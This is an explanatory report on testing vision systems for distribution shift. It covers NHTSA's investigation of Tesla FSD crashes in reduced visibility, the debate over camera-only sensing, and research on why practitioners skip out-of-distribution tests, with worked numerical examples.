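The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, according to Krisher's *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). The update that followed seems to have been a response to such crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, mentions updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes.

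NHTSA's description of the problem has become narrower. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the case, described a failure of the car's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA was describing a failure of the degradation detector to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Fog limits what any camera can record, so the narrower question is whether the car warns its driver in time. NHTSA also excludes conditions that a car can clear, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights, so most night driving is outside the investigation.

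The 3.2 million cars include every Tesla in the United States on which anyone has ever activated FSD, so comparing nine crashes with that total may make the risk look smaller than it is. To estimate the risk, NHTSA would need to know how many miles those cars drove on FSD in glare, fog or dust, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The crash count may also grow, since NHTSA is analysing six more incidents. An earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, began with 11 reports of cars hitting parked emergency vehicles. Krisher writes that NHTSA eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot.

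### Late warnings

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the degradation detector either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver "until immediately before the crash occurred". NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA describes these findings as a concern raised by the available data and is examining them further.

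A warning just before impact leaves hardly any time to act. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75. Under the formula in Vassilev and colleagues' stop-sign study, a driver who reacts in one second needs 81 metres to stop, or 2.9 seconds' notice. A driver who has looked away and takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 123 metres, or 4.4 seconds' notice. If fog hides the vehicle until it is 60 metres away, neither driver can stop in time. Even a computer that reacted in half a second would need 67 metres.

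The detector therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before an object that could be missed appears in it. The car can then slow down or hand over to the driver early. At 83 km/h, a car with a one-second reaction time could stop within the 60 metres.

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. On that view, a driver who sees fog should take over with or without a warning. This is a reasonable point about responsibility, but it assumes that drivers can tell when the software is struggling. In its July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that avoiding the hazard was up to them. A driver whose car has handled light mist for an hour has little reason to expect trouble in thicker fog.

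Tesla's own analysis was that the updated detector might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds. Three out of nine is also a very imprecise estimate of how often the update would help. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, which they were not, the Wilson interval would run from 12% to 65%. The analysis gives no reason to think the update would have made a difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

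### Crashes that may be missing from the count

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes involving FSD. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period under study. Analysts can count crashes in glare only if a person or program recorded the glare, and a degradation detector that misses the glare won't record it. If they searched only for crashes with a visibility alert, they would leave out those in which the detector failed completely.

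In August 2025, NHTSA also opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), after receiving numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla had to report most of those crashes within one or five days of learning about them. The seven-month gap after the Rimrock crash does not by itself prove that Tesla missed a deadline, because the reporting period begins when the company receives notice of a crash.

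### The July 2026 letter as a test plan

The July letter is the most useful document for anyone who has to test a vision system. These are some of the results that NHTSA asks Tesla to provide:

| Measurement or record | Detail requested |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance at which the system detects an object, and at which it classifies one | Clear air, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight |
| Accuracy of relative speed | The same four conditions |
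| Time from an obscured view first appearing to its recognition, from recognition to an alert, and from the alert to FSD switching off | Each condition, and each severity, in which FSD hands over control |
| Validation before or after the 2021 move to cameras alone | Reduced visibility specifically |
| Correct and false alarms, and missed cases | Two versions of the degradation software, with their alarm thresholds |
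| Number of training, validation and test examples | Those that show fog, glare or airborne dust |

The detection distances and alert times need to be read together. Detecting an object 60 metres away in fog may be adequate at 50 km/h but not at 100 km/h, when the car travels 56 metres during a two-second delay before an alert. NHTSA separates detection from classification because a system may detect something ahead well before it can tell whether it is a lorry or an overhead sign. It also asks for measurements of severity where possible, such as visibility range or fog density.

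The validation done around the 2021 change would be the most direct evidence in the dispute about radar. Comparing crash rates before and after 2021 would not settle the dispute, because the software, the number of cars and the roads on which people used FSD may all have changed too. A paired test would be much better. Engineers could record drives in fog with cameras and radar, run the software on each recording with and without the radar data, and count the objects that only one version detects.

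The number of training examples helps show whether fog is an extreme shift for this model. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common" in driving, but they may be rare in Tesla's training data. The agency also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the degradation software, which would let its staff check what the labels mean in practice.

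False alarms are the main reason not to make the detector as sensitive as possible. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor on 10 of 1,000 drives, and the detector catches 9 of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other 990. About 85% of its alarms would be false, and drivers might learn to ignore them. NHTSA asks about this trade-off for every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections or unnecessary braking in poor visibility. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Too many false alarms are one possible reason, but NHTSA does not report Tesla's reason.

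NHTSA also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term its internal documents often use as a measure of performance, and to provide any earlier definitions. In software, a regression usually means that something that used to work has stopped working, much like a harmful flip in a paired evaluation. In another request, the agency lists 15 public statements, including chief executive Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each matches what the system has demonstrated in testing or deployment.

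None of this shows which tests Tesla ran. If Tesla lacks the exact distances and speeds, NHTSA allows it to submit comparable test data or, if it has no data, to explain how it expects performance to change. In its first letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency had already asked for all tests and analyses related to the alleged defect.

One of the documents Tesla supplied in reply is titled "Radar Saves Us". In July 2026 NHTSA asked for the test records, data and internal discussions behind it, because it appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title does not show what Tesla's engineers measured or concluded.

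### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Musk has argued that radar makes the system worse. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said none existed at the time. Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla's approach, says high-resolution radar is now widely available. It also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of the change.

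A noisy second sensor can indeed do harm if the car combines the readings badly. Suppose the car needs to know how far to the left or right another vehicle is, to tell whether it is in the same lane. The camera's typical error is 0.5 metres in clear air and 5 metres in fog, the radar's is 2 metres in both, and the two sensors err independently. The best method gives each reading a weight of 1 ÷ error², which produces:

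combined error = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ camera error² + 1 ÷ radar error²)

| Method | Error in clear air (m) | Error in fog (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Simple average of both | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Best weights for clear air, kept in fog | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Best weights for the current conditions | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The simple average doubles the error in clear air, which is roughly Musk's point. With the right weights, adding radar doesn't increase the error in clear air and removes more than half of the error in fog. But the car can choose the right weights only if it detects that its camera has got worse. If it keeps the clear-air weights in fog, the radar barely helps. A car with radar would therefore still need a good degradation detector. The numbers are invented, and only measurements of the real sensors could show whether Tesla's old radar was worth keeping.

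According to NHTSA's summary of an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the name means that the network reads the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed image, this could avoid losses from processing, but not from saturated pixels. The claim also doesn't cover fog and dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results, the hardware and software versions that have the feature, and its assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

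### The investigation in December 2026

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and validation around the 2021 change. The answers about detection distances and warning times were still due in August. Tesla asked for the extra time to locate and compile the items requested, which suggests that it expected to find some validation records from around 2021 but does not show how thorough that validation was.

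As of early December 2026, none of these answers is public, and NHTSA has announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Much of the evidence may never be released. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of Tesla's first answers confidential permanently. Tesla argued that they would help competitors, because they describe what FSD can do in reduced visibility and contain Tesla's own analysis of its effectiveness, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later answer, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Other carmakers and outside researchers therefore cannot learn from whatever tests Tesla has run.

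An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule, NHTSA would decide this case by about September 2027. The Autopilot investigation ended after a recall, but NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA announced that closure on 2 July 2026, the same day it sent Tesla the 24 requests about glare, fog and dust.

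## Why some teams see no need to test

NHTSA can order Tesla to describe its tests in fog, but most teams that build vision models never receive such an order and decide for themselves what to check before release. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to decide what to check in a model, using a task that included a distribution shift. Most did not bring up the shift, and several said they would not worry about it.

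### A room classifier for blind users

In the scenario, a company wants to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. An intern, who has since left, trained a classifier to distinguish bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. He collected pictures through Google searches, added flipped, cropped and brightness-adjusted copies, and used them to fine-tune a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. Participants had to decide whether the company could release the model or should improve it first. Each received the test accuracy, a confusion matrix, and some sample pictures with the model's predictions.

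The sample pictures were sharp and showed fancy rooms. The interviewers stressed that these came from the web and that the real pictures would be everyday ones taken by the users. A blind user may not notice that the lamp is off or that the camera is pointing at the ceiling.

The participants had all worked in industry or public organisations for at least three years. Four had built a vision model only a few times, seven had less than four years' experience developing them, and seven had more. In interviews of about an hour, they described what they would do, and the interviewers then asked about steps they had left out.

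Two participants, both highly experienced, raised robustness to natural changes such as brightness. One would look for another dataset, because phone pictures taken on a cloudy day could be very dark. The other guessed that the training pictures came from catalogues and did "not expect the model to work well" in people's homes. Six participants worried about wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. Of the 14 with medium or high experience, 75% discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them. (That would be 10.5 people, so the real number was presumably ten or eleven.)

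These results describe what people said about a hypothetical task, which may differ from what they do at work. Someone with an hour to talk may leave out a check they would get to in a month. The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited it through their own network, professional social networks and referrals. Even if it were random, the Wilson interval for two people out of 18 would run from 3% to 33%. But the scenario was also easier than real work, because it left out competing pressures such as cost and staffing and contained strong hints about the problem.

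### Plans to collect representative data

Several participants said they did not care about distribution shift because they would try to get a "representative" training set anyway. This is sound in principle, because if the training pictures are a random sample of the pictures the model will receive, there is no shift, and an ordinary held-out test gives a fair estimate of accuracy in use. Collecting pictures from blind users would also help the room classifier more than testing alone, which does not improve the model.

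In the scenario, though, the representative data was planned but not yet collected. The intern had trained the model on pictures from the web, and the company had to decide about that model. Once a team has pictures from blind users, it can run an OOD test in an afternoon by scoring the existing model on them. A few participants proposed something similar. They would evaluate the model on new pictures representative of real use, and would suspect that it had learned the wrong features if it made more errors there.

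Such a test can be small. Twenty volunteers who each photographed five rooms would supply 100 pictures. If the model got 60 of them right, the margin of error would be about 10 points, which is enough to show that the 80% test accuracy one participant mentioned was too high for these users. (The true margin would be a little wider, because pictures from one home resemble each other.)

Establishing that a training set is representative is much harder. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) says it is extremely difficult to specify the whole population of images that a vision model is meant to handle. Carmakers have a partial solution. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one interviewee said that engineers can sort camera data by the descriptions in the operating conditions to find which kinds of picture they lack. Another said that some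 required data, such as pictures with animals in them, is still hard to collect. Balayn and colleagues add that contracts or privacy can prevent collection altogether. Many people, for example, would presumably hesitate to send a company photographs of their bathroom.

The same difficulty affects OOD tests. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* also raises the question of which shifts, and how many, a model must handle before anyone should trust it. No test set can answer that question. But a test of named conditions needs only enough pictures of each one. It doesn't have to include every condition in the right proportion, as a representative training set does.

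Even a perfectly representative dataset includes few pictures of rare conditions, such as a room in near darkness, so those conditions would still need a separate test.

### Confidence in a high accuracy score

"The accuracy is what counts the most for lots of my projects," one participant said, adding that at 99.9% they stop looking at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a model's answer. The remark was about checking how a model reaches its answers, not about testing it under shift, but a high enough score can make any further check seem unnecessary. Another participant wanted more than 95% accuracy for the room classifier because its users are blind and safety comes first. That threshold is sensible, but it means little until someone specifies which pictures the model has to get right.

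A later survey weakly supports the idea that practitioners think of accuracy first. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports answers to an open question about which properties people usually test, or should test. Predictive quality came up most often by far, but accuracy itself made up only about 19% of the 128 answers. The question also did not separate what people test from what they think they should test.

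In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested how well vision-language models keep their high accuracy for blind users. They gave four models 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind or low-vision people. Of these, 729 were good and 1,130 had a problem such as blur, bad framing or rotation. The table shows the percentage of products each model identified correctly.

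| Model | Good photographs | Photographs with any problem | Photographs with several problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 71.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8 | 36.1 | 27.8 |

GPT-4.1 would easily meet a 95% pass mark on the good photographs, but its error rate on the others was about 17 times as high. Llama and Molmo scored almost the same on the good photographs, but when rotation was the only problem, Llama identified 71% of the products and Molmo 35%. Although there were only 55 such photographs, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and a team could not have predicted it from the scores on good photographs.

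A high score is still useful, though more for choosing a model than for estimating how many errors it will make. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model on both kinds of photograph, which fits the finding of Miller and colleagues that ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy under shift.

The size of the drop won't carry over directly to the room classifier. Garg and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it included the right product, brand and variety, and in a blurred picture small print is harder to recognise than a bed. On the other hand, they left out photographs that most labellers found unrecognisable, so the test lacks the worst pictures that blind users take. The good and bad photographs also show different products, but after accounting for label shape and large panels of text in a statistical model, the researchers still linked blur, bad framing and rotation to far more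 errors.

### The view that fairness does not arise

One highly experienced participant said unfairness was not a concern for the room classifier, perhaps because the model labels rooms rather than people. But Balayn and colleagues point out that rooms can look different in different parts of the world. A model trained on pictures of fancy homes might do worse in a one-room flat, and its errors would then fall mostly on poorer users.

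Another participant noticed that even the correct label can vary, because what people call a kitchen or a dining room depends on the person and the culture. If a family cooks and eats in one room and calls it the dining room, the label "kitchen" is wrong for them. This resembles the case of the two hospitals with different grading scales.

The users of this product also have a disability that affects the photographs the model receives. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images, and two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. A team that tests only on sharp, well-framed pictures leaves out the poor ones that its users struggle most to avoid. Researchers have often left these out too, treating low-quality pictures as edge cases. Garg and colleagues cite a study in which only 46% of 265 photographs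 of medicine packages taken by blind people were legible. In their own survey, 45% of respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label.

A team could accept all of this and still call it an accuracy problem. What the team calls it matters less than whether its test includes photographs taken by blind people in many kinds of homes.

### Failures that did not come to mind

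Most participants did not think of looking for hidden failures until the interviewers asked, so they gave no argument against it. Their training may partly explain this. None had taken a course that taught a process for handling model failures, and they had built their own from colleagues, blog posts and past projects.

The order of the participants' checks probably mattered too. Highly experienced participants usually started with the network's structure and the balance of the data, and examined the content of the images last. That order makes sense when a model does badly on its own test set and the cause is unknown. But an in-distribution test cannot reveal a shift, so an engineer who looks at the images only after seeing bad results may never find it.

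The high share of practitioners who could discuss hidden failures once prompted suggests that many already had the knowledge, although interviewers' questions also hint at the answer they want. If they did, a release form could prompt them too, if it included a question about who took the training pictures and who will take the pictures the model receives in use. Balayn and colleagues recommend guidance for practitioners, possibly a checklist, but they did not test whether it would help.

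More recent evidence also shows that practitioners support such checks when someone describes them. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits. An audit here means a structured assessment of whether the evidence supports a claim that a system will keep working when conditions change. "Agree" and "strongly agree" made up 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings. However, agreeing with a requirement in a survey takes little effort, and the ratings do not show how many of these people carry out such audits. The result is therefore compatible with that of Balayn and colleagues, whose participants also had more to say about hidden failures once someone raised the subject.

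### Learning from production

Some engineers have a more considered reason to limit testing before release: they learn more from real use. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022. The title exaggerates a remark by an engineer at a cloud-computing company, who said that before production (real use by customers) they lacked "a good idea" of how models would behave there. In an earlier version of the paper, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), the same engineer makes a similar remark about only the early stage of a release.

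The engineer was describing staged release, in which a new model runs first on test machines, then for a small share of users, then for more. Engineers check the results before each step. Some companies include a shadow stage, in which the new model makes predictions on live data but users never see them. Engineers also add failures from real use to their test data and regularly retrain the model on fresh data. One team retrained daily so that a drop in performance would not last longer than a day.

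Teams have good reason to rely on this process for many products. Live data contains the real mix of cameras, places and users, including conditions nobody would have put in a test plan. A fixed test set gets out of date, and most of the faults the engineers described were one-offs that would have been hard to anticipate. In the 2022 version, participants did not seem very worried about slow, natural drift because they found that frequent retraining solved it. One could not think of a good example of such drift at their company. For a photo app that suggests album titles, a team could reasonably run a quick test, release the model to 1% of users and learn the rest from their corrections, because errors do little harm and users can fix them within seconds.

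The case is much weaker for rare conditions. Suppose an app receives a million photographs a day and its team sends 1% of them to a new model for a week, for a total of 70,000. If a dangerous condition occurs in one photograph in 100,000, there is about a 50% chance that it won't appear at all. A release in June won't include low winter sun, however many users take part. Retraining can make this worse. If a team retrains a model in September using only the latest 90 days of images, the training data will contain no winter images.

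When errors can cause severe harm, a small first stage of deployment puts fewer people at risk, but someone still suffers the first failure. The engineers who worked on self-driving cars did not rely on production to find such failures. One described the need to check the model on particular scenarios, such as pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts. Another, whose company had standardised its tests, said, "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad." Shankar and colleagues found that companies with higher-stakes uses created dedicated teams to manage this testing. Despite what its title suggests, the study is therefore poor support for releasing a dangerous system with little testing.

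Learning from production also depends on finding out which answers were wrong. An engineer in finance said feedback came at least two weeks late and sometimes never came. Another engineer's company spent two to three years building a system for people to label live data as often as possible. Recommendation systems avoid the problem because a user either clicks on a suggestion or ignores it. But a blind user may have no way to tell that the room classifier is wrong. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, more than half of respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

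Late labels also make frequent retraining less effective. Suppose the factory retrains its model every day on the latest 90 days of labelled plates, and labels take two weeks to arrive. The factory tightens the scratch limit on 1 April. On 14 April, every label in the training data still follows the old limit. By 1 May, after thirty retrainings, the newest labels are for plates from 17 April, so only 17 of the 90 days of labels follow the new limit, unless somebody has relabelled the earlier plates.

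None of the engineers reported a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain. One called the choice "finger to the wind", and one company started a new training run whenever the last one finished, every three or four hours. This may work well enough where labels are plentiful, but it means that frequent retraining is not by itself evidence that a team retrains often enough.

The interviews cover many kinds of companies but little computer vision. Two of the 18 engineers worked on self-driving cars and one on a system that reads text in images. Most of the others worked in areas such as advertising, finance and cloud computing, where natural drift may be easier to handle than in a camera system whose labels require a person with a magnifier.

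The room-classifier company could still use the shadow stage. Volunteers could photograph their homes, sighted helpers could label the pictures, and the company could compare the model's answers with the labels before any user relied on the model. The company would learn how the model handles real pictures without making blind people discover its errors.

### Trust in large pretrained models

The interviews in both studies predate current vision-language models. A team today might skip tests because it believes that a model's billions of training images already cover every kind of light and blur, but no study seems to have documented vision teams giving this reason. Research on current practice has partly moved to language products. For example, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on 2025 interviews about how practitioners evaluate these products.

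The closest evidence concerns machine-learning services that companies rent from cloud providers instead of building their own. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025) lists failure to monitor for data drift as a misuse. In its survey of 50 practitioners, 35% reported difficulties with testing and 40% with monitoring. These figures show that some practitioners find the work hard, but not whether any believe a ready-made model makes it unnecessary.

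This belief is partly true, whether or not teams hold it. Larger models lost much less accuracy than small ones on the badly exposed photographs in ImageNet-ES, and the best models matched or beat people on most distortions in LAION-C. GPT-4.1 lost 24 points on problem photographs taken by blind people, compared with 51 for Molmo, but GPT-4.1 still failed on a quarter of them. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) similarly concludes that large vision models score highly on benchmarks, but that robustness to noise and changed data remains a challenge.

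Models newer than GPT-4.1 will probably do better on these photographs. A team can measure how much better by running the new model on the same photographs, but cannot infer it from the size of the training set. Once someone has collected and labelled photographs from real users, repeating the test on each new model takes little work, so rapid progress in pretrained models makes a good test set more useful.

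## What stops teams that want to test

Engineers who know that a shift could harm their model may still release it without testing for that shift, because they have too few images of rare conditions or because nobody has decided which conditions the model must handle. Researchers have documented such obstacles at length. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pools interviews and surveys covering more than 4,758 practitioners. Studies that test a remedy are much harder to find.

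### What practitioners report

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. They recruited 63 through social media, mostly by LinkedIn message, and paid another 28 through Prolific, a research recruitment website. Of the 91, 70% had encountered problems with a model in production. The researchers sorted the problems people described into seven themes, and model performance made up 38%. The shares add up to 100%, so this is a share of the problems, not of the practitioners. The theme also includes badly formatted data and false statements by language models, so the 38% doesn't measure drift alone.

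In the same survey, 77% said they monitor their systems. About three-quarters of them had run into problems, compared with about half of those who don't monitor. This is probably because some teams start monitoring after something goes wrong, and some teams that don't monitor never notice their problems.

According to Naveed and colleagues, *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), an earlier survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, found that most models in production had no monitoring at all. This finding and the 77% can both be true, because the 77% counts people rather than models. If ten engineers run five models each, and eight of them monitor only one model, then 80% of the engineers monitor but 84% of the models are unmonitored. The two samples may also differ.

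*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey specifically about robustness. The researchers advertised it on LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists, and encouraged participants to share it. Of 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished, and the analysis covers 30. When asked to pick their five main challenges in production from a list, 19 chose silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without an error message, and 17 chose out-of-distribution data. To detect model failures, 19 rely on user feedback and 16 on monitoring tools. User feedback is a poor way to detect failures in a product like the room classifier, whose users may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

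These surveys cover all kinds of machine learning, and people with strong views on a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. The surveys are therefore better evidence that an obstacle exists than of how many vision teams face it. Three interview studies with companies that build cars and their sensors are more relevant to vision, but the largest has only 20 participants.

### Finding and labelling rare conditions

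Practitioners report that test data is hard to collect. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which draws on 87 survey responses and seven interviews with senior practitioners, lists test data collection among the main concerns. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty from interviews with 22 developers.

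The factory example shows why a random sample takes so much time and labor. The factory's line carries 10,000 plates a day. If 1% have scratches and low sun falls on 1%, about one scratched plate a day passes in low sun. The factory's pass rule calls for 61 such plates, so collecting them would take two months, and staff would have to measure about 610,000 plates to find them. With a light sensor beside the belt, staff could measure only the 100 plates a day that pass in low sun, which would cut the measuring by 99% but take just as many days. Staff could instead put 61 plates with known scratches on the belt on a sunny evening, which would take about an hour.

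Carmakers can't stage a child running into the road in night rain, so they depend more on labelling what their cars happen to record. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people, chosen for their expertise, from six companies and four research organisations about the instructions for labelling driving data. The interviewees said that some teams could label only 20% of the data they collected, and that annotators often skipped difficult cases to meet their quotas.

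A model looks better when annotators skip hard pictures. Suppose a test set has 950 ordinary pictures, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. If annotators skip 40 of the hard pictures, the overall score rises from 93.3% to 94.6%. More seriously, the separate score for hard pictures is then based on only ten images and has a margin of error of about 30 points.

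Teams also cut back on checking labels. One interviewee described reducing manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. If a batch contains ten wrong labels, that raises the chance of missing all of them from about 35% to 60%. Another interviewee said that repairing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. If careful labelling costs £1 a picture, hurried labelling costs 50p and each repair costs £3, hurrying saves money only when fewer than one picture in six needs a repair, or when errors go unrepaired because nobody looks for them.

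Evidence supports some ways of reducing the cost. Staged photography works for objects that fit in a room, as the ImageNet-ES and MVTec datasets show. Choosing which pictures to label can also help. Wei and colleagues ranked pictures by earlier models' confidence, which finds many failures under mild changes of light but few extra under extreme ones. Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees recommended artificial pictures of rare events, but artificial fog has been a poor guide to performance in real fog. One interviewee tentatively suggested bonuses for accurate work on hard cases, which the study did not try.

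### A requirement that no test can settle

For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people, eight at five companies and two academics who had worked in industry. Most worked on cars or sensors. Contacts at the companies proposed the candidates. Six of the ten described missing requirements for how varied or complete the data must be. One recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

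The answer to that question can decide whether a model passes. The winter detector is right on 96% of day images and 76% of night images. If its only written requirement is to be right 90% of the time, it would pass a test on day images and fail one on night images.

| Share of night images in the test | Overall accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | Pass |
| 30% | 90% | Pass, just |
| 50% | 86% | Fail |

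The detector is the same in every row, so whoever assembles the test set determines the result, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing the share of night images. Setting a separate pass mark for each condition solves this part of the problem, because the team then needs enough night images but doesn't have to agree on their share of the test set.

The team still has to say which conditions count. A model passes when:

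score in each condition ≥ pass mark, for every condition in the operating range

If nobody has defined the operating range, the rule gives no definite answer. Suppose the factory's contract requires the model to find 90% of scratched plates "in normal factory lighting". In the test it finds 95% at 600 lux, 92% at 300 lux and 60% at 100 lux. The supplier can argue that 100 lux is not normal, and the factory can reply that it happens whenever a row of lamps fails. Both readings fit the contract. More photographs would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not settle the argument. A monitor also can't raise an alarm when conditions leave the operating range if nobody has defined its limits.

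Labels need definitions as well. Saeeda and colleagues give the example of uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If two annotators decide differently, whether a prediction counts as correct depends on whose labels the team uses.

Teams can fix this by writing the range down in measurable terms before testing, such as "300 to 600 lux at the belt". The stop-sign study by Vassilev and colleagues shows that this can produce a clear pass-or-fail requirement, in their case that the detectors recognise the sign before the stopping distance. None of the interview studies compares teams with and without such a document.

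A written operating range can also be too narrow. Heyn and colleagues list as one challenge that the design domain, their term for this range, depends on the data available. A team that has no pictures taken in snow may leave snow out. This is honest if the car's self-driving is disabled in snow. Otherwise, the model passes only because the document omits a condition it would fail.

### Requirements that go out of date

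A good requirement can become outdated when the product changes. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) call the build-up of incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements "requirements debt". They interviewed 16 people and report that they came from 13 companies and three research institutes, although their list names only 14 different organisations. They describe how a new sensor can change the resolution, range or field of view while the old acceptance criteria stay in force. Suppose the factory's criteria say that a scratch must be at least ten pixels long to count. A camera with twice the resolution would then count scratches half as long, although the customer's limit had not changed.

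The interviewees did say that things keep changing. One recalled that car safety tests used to mean only Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, whereas individual countries now adjust the tests. The idea that such changes create a growing debt is largely the researchers' explanation. They report that participants also described delayed validation and gaps in documentation, though most of the remarks they quote are about changing technology. The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers did not count outdated requirements or link them to failures in use, so the study can't show how much harm it does.

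Frequent updates add to the work even when the requirements stay the same. Li et al. and You et al. both report trouble with regressions when a new version replaces an old one. One of Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees would accept a regression if it came with an improvement somewhere more important. That rule is sensible only if someone has ranked the conditions beforehand, because otherwise a team could use some gain to excuse almost any loss.

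Saeeda and Abraham recommend a register of requirements that need rechecking, and closer links between requirements, data and model versions. They tested neither recommendation. The factory could adopt a simple version by adding a line to its purchasing form to record whether a new camera, lamp or supplier affects the model's test plan.

### Responsibility split between teams

There is less evidence that fragmented ownership stops teams from testing than the popularity of this explanation might suggest. Saeeda and Abraham attribute part of requirements debt to fragmented ownership and unclear accountability, but they make this claim in their discussion section and support it with earlier literature. Practitioners' statements are less specific. Ten of the 30 participants in Abdelkader and colleagues' study chose difficulties collaborating in mixed teams as one of their main challenges in integrating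 models. In Saeeda and colleagues' interviews, a machine-learning expert said that annotators sometimes don't understand why they are labelling something.

Necessary work could go undone when responsibility for a model is split between departments. If the factory tightens its scratch limit, the quality department knows the new rule, the data team holds the old labels and an outside supplier maintains the model. Each can do its own job properly without anyone relabelling the test plates. No one has refused to do the work, so there is no dispute for a manager to notice.

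Terminology can also be an obstacle. Participants in Abdelkader and colleagues' study found "out-of-distribution data" among the hardest terms to understand or communicate. *Exploring ML testing in practice* describes how four practitioners at Axis Communications, a maker of network cameras, and four researchers reviewed 180 studies of testing and built a shared list of terms for the challenges. This shows that a company and researchers can agree on a vocabulary, but it is not yet evidence that agreement leads to more testing.

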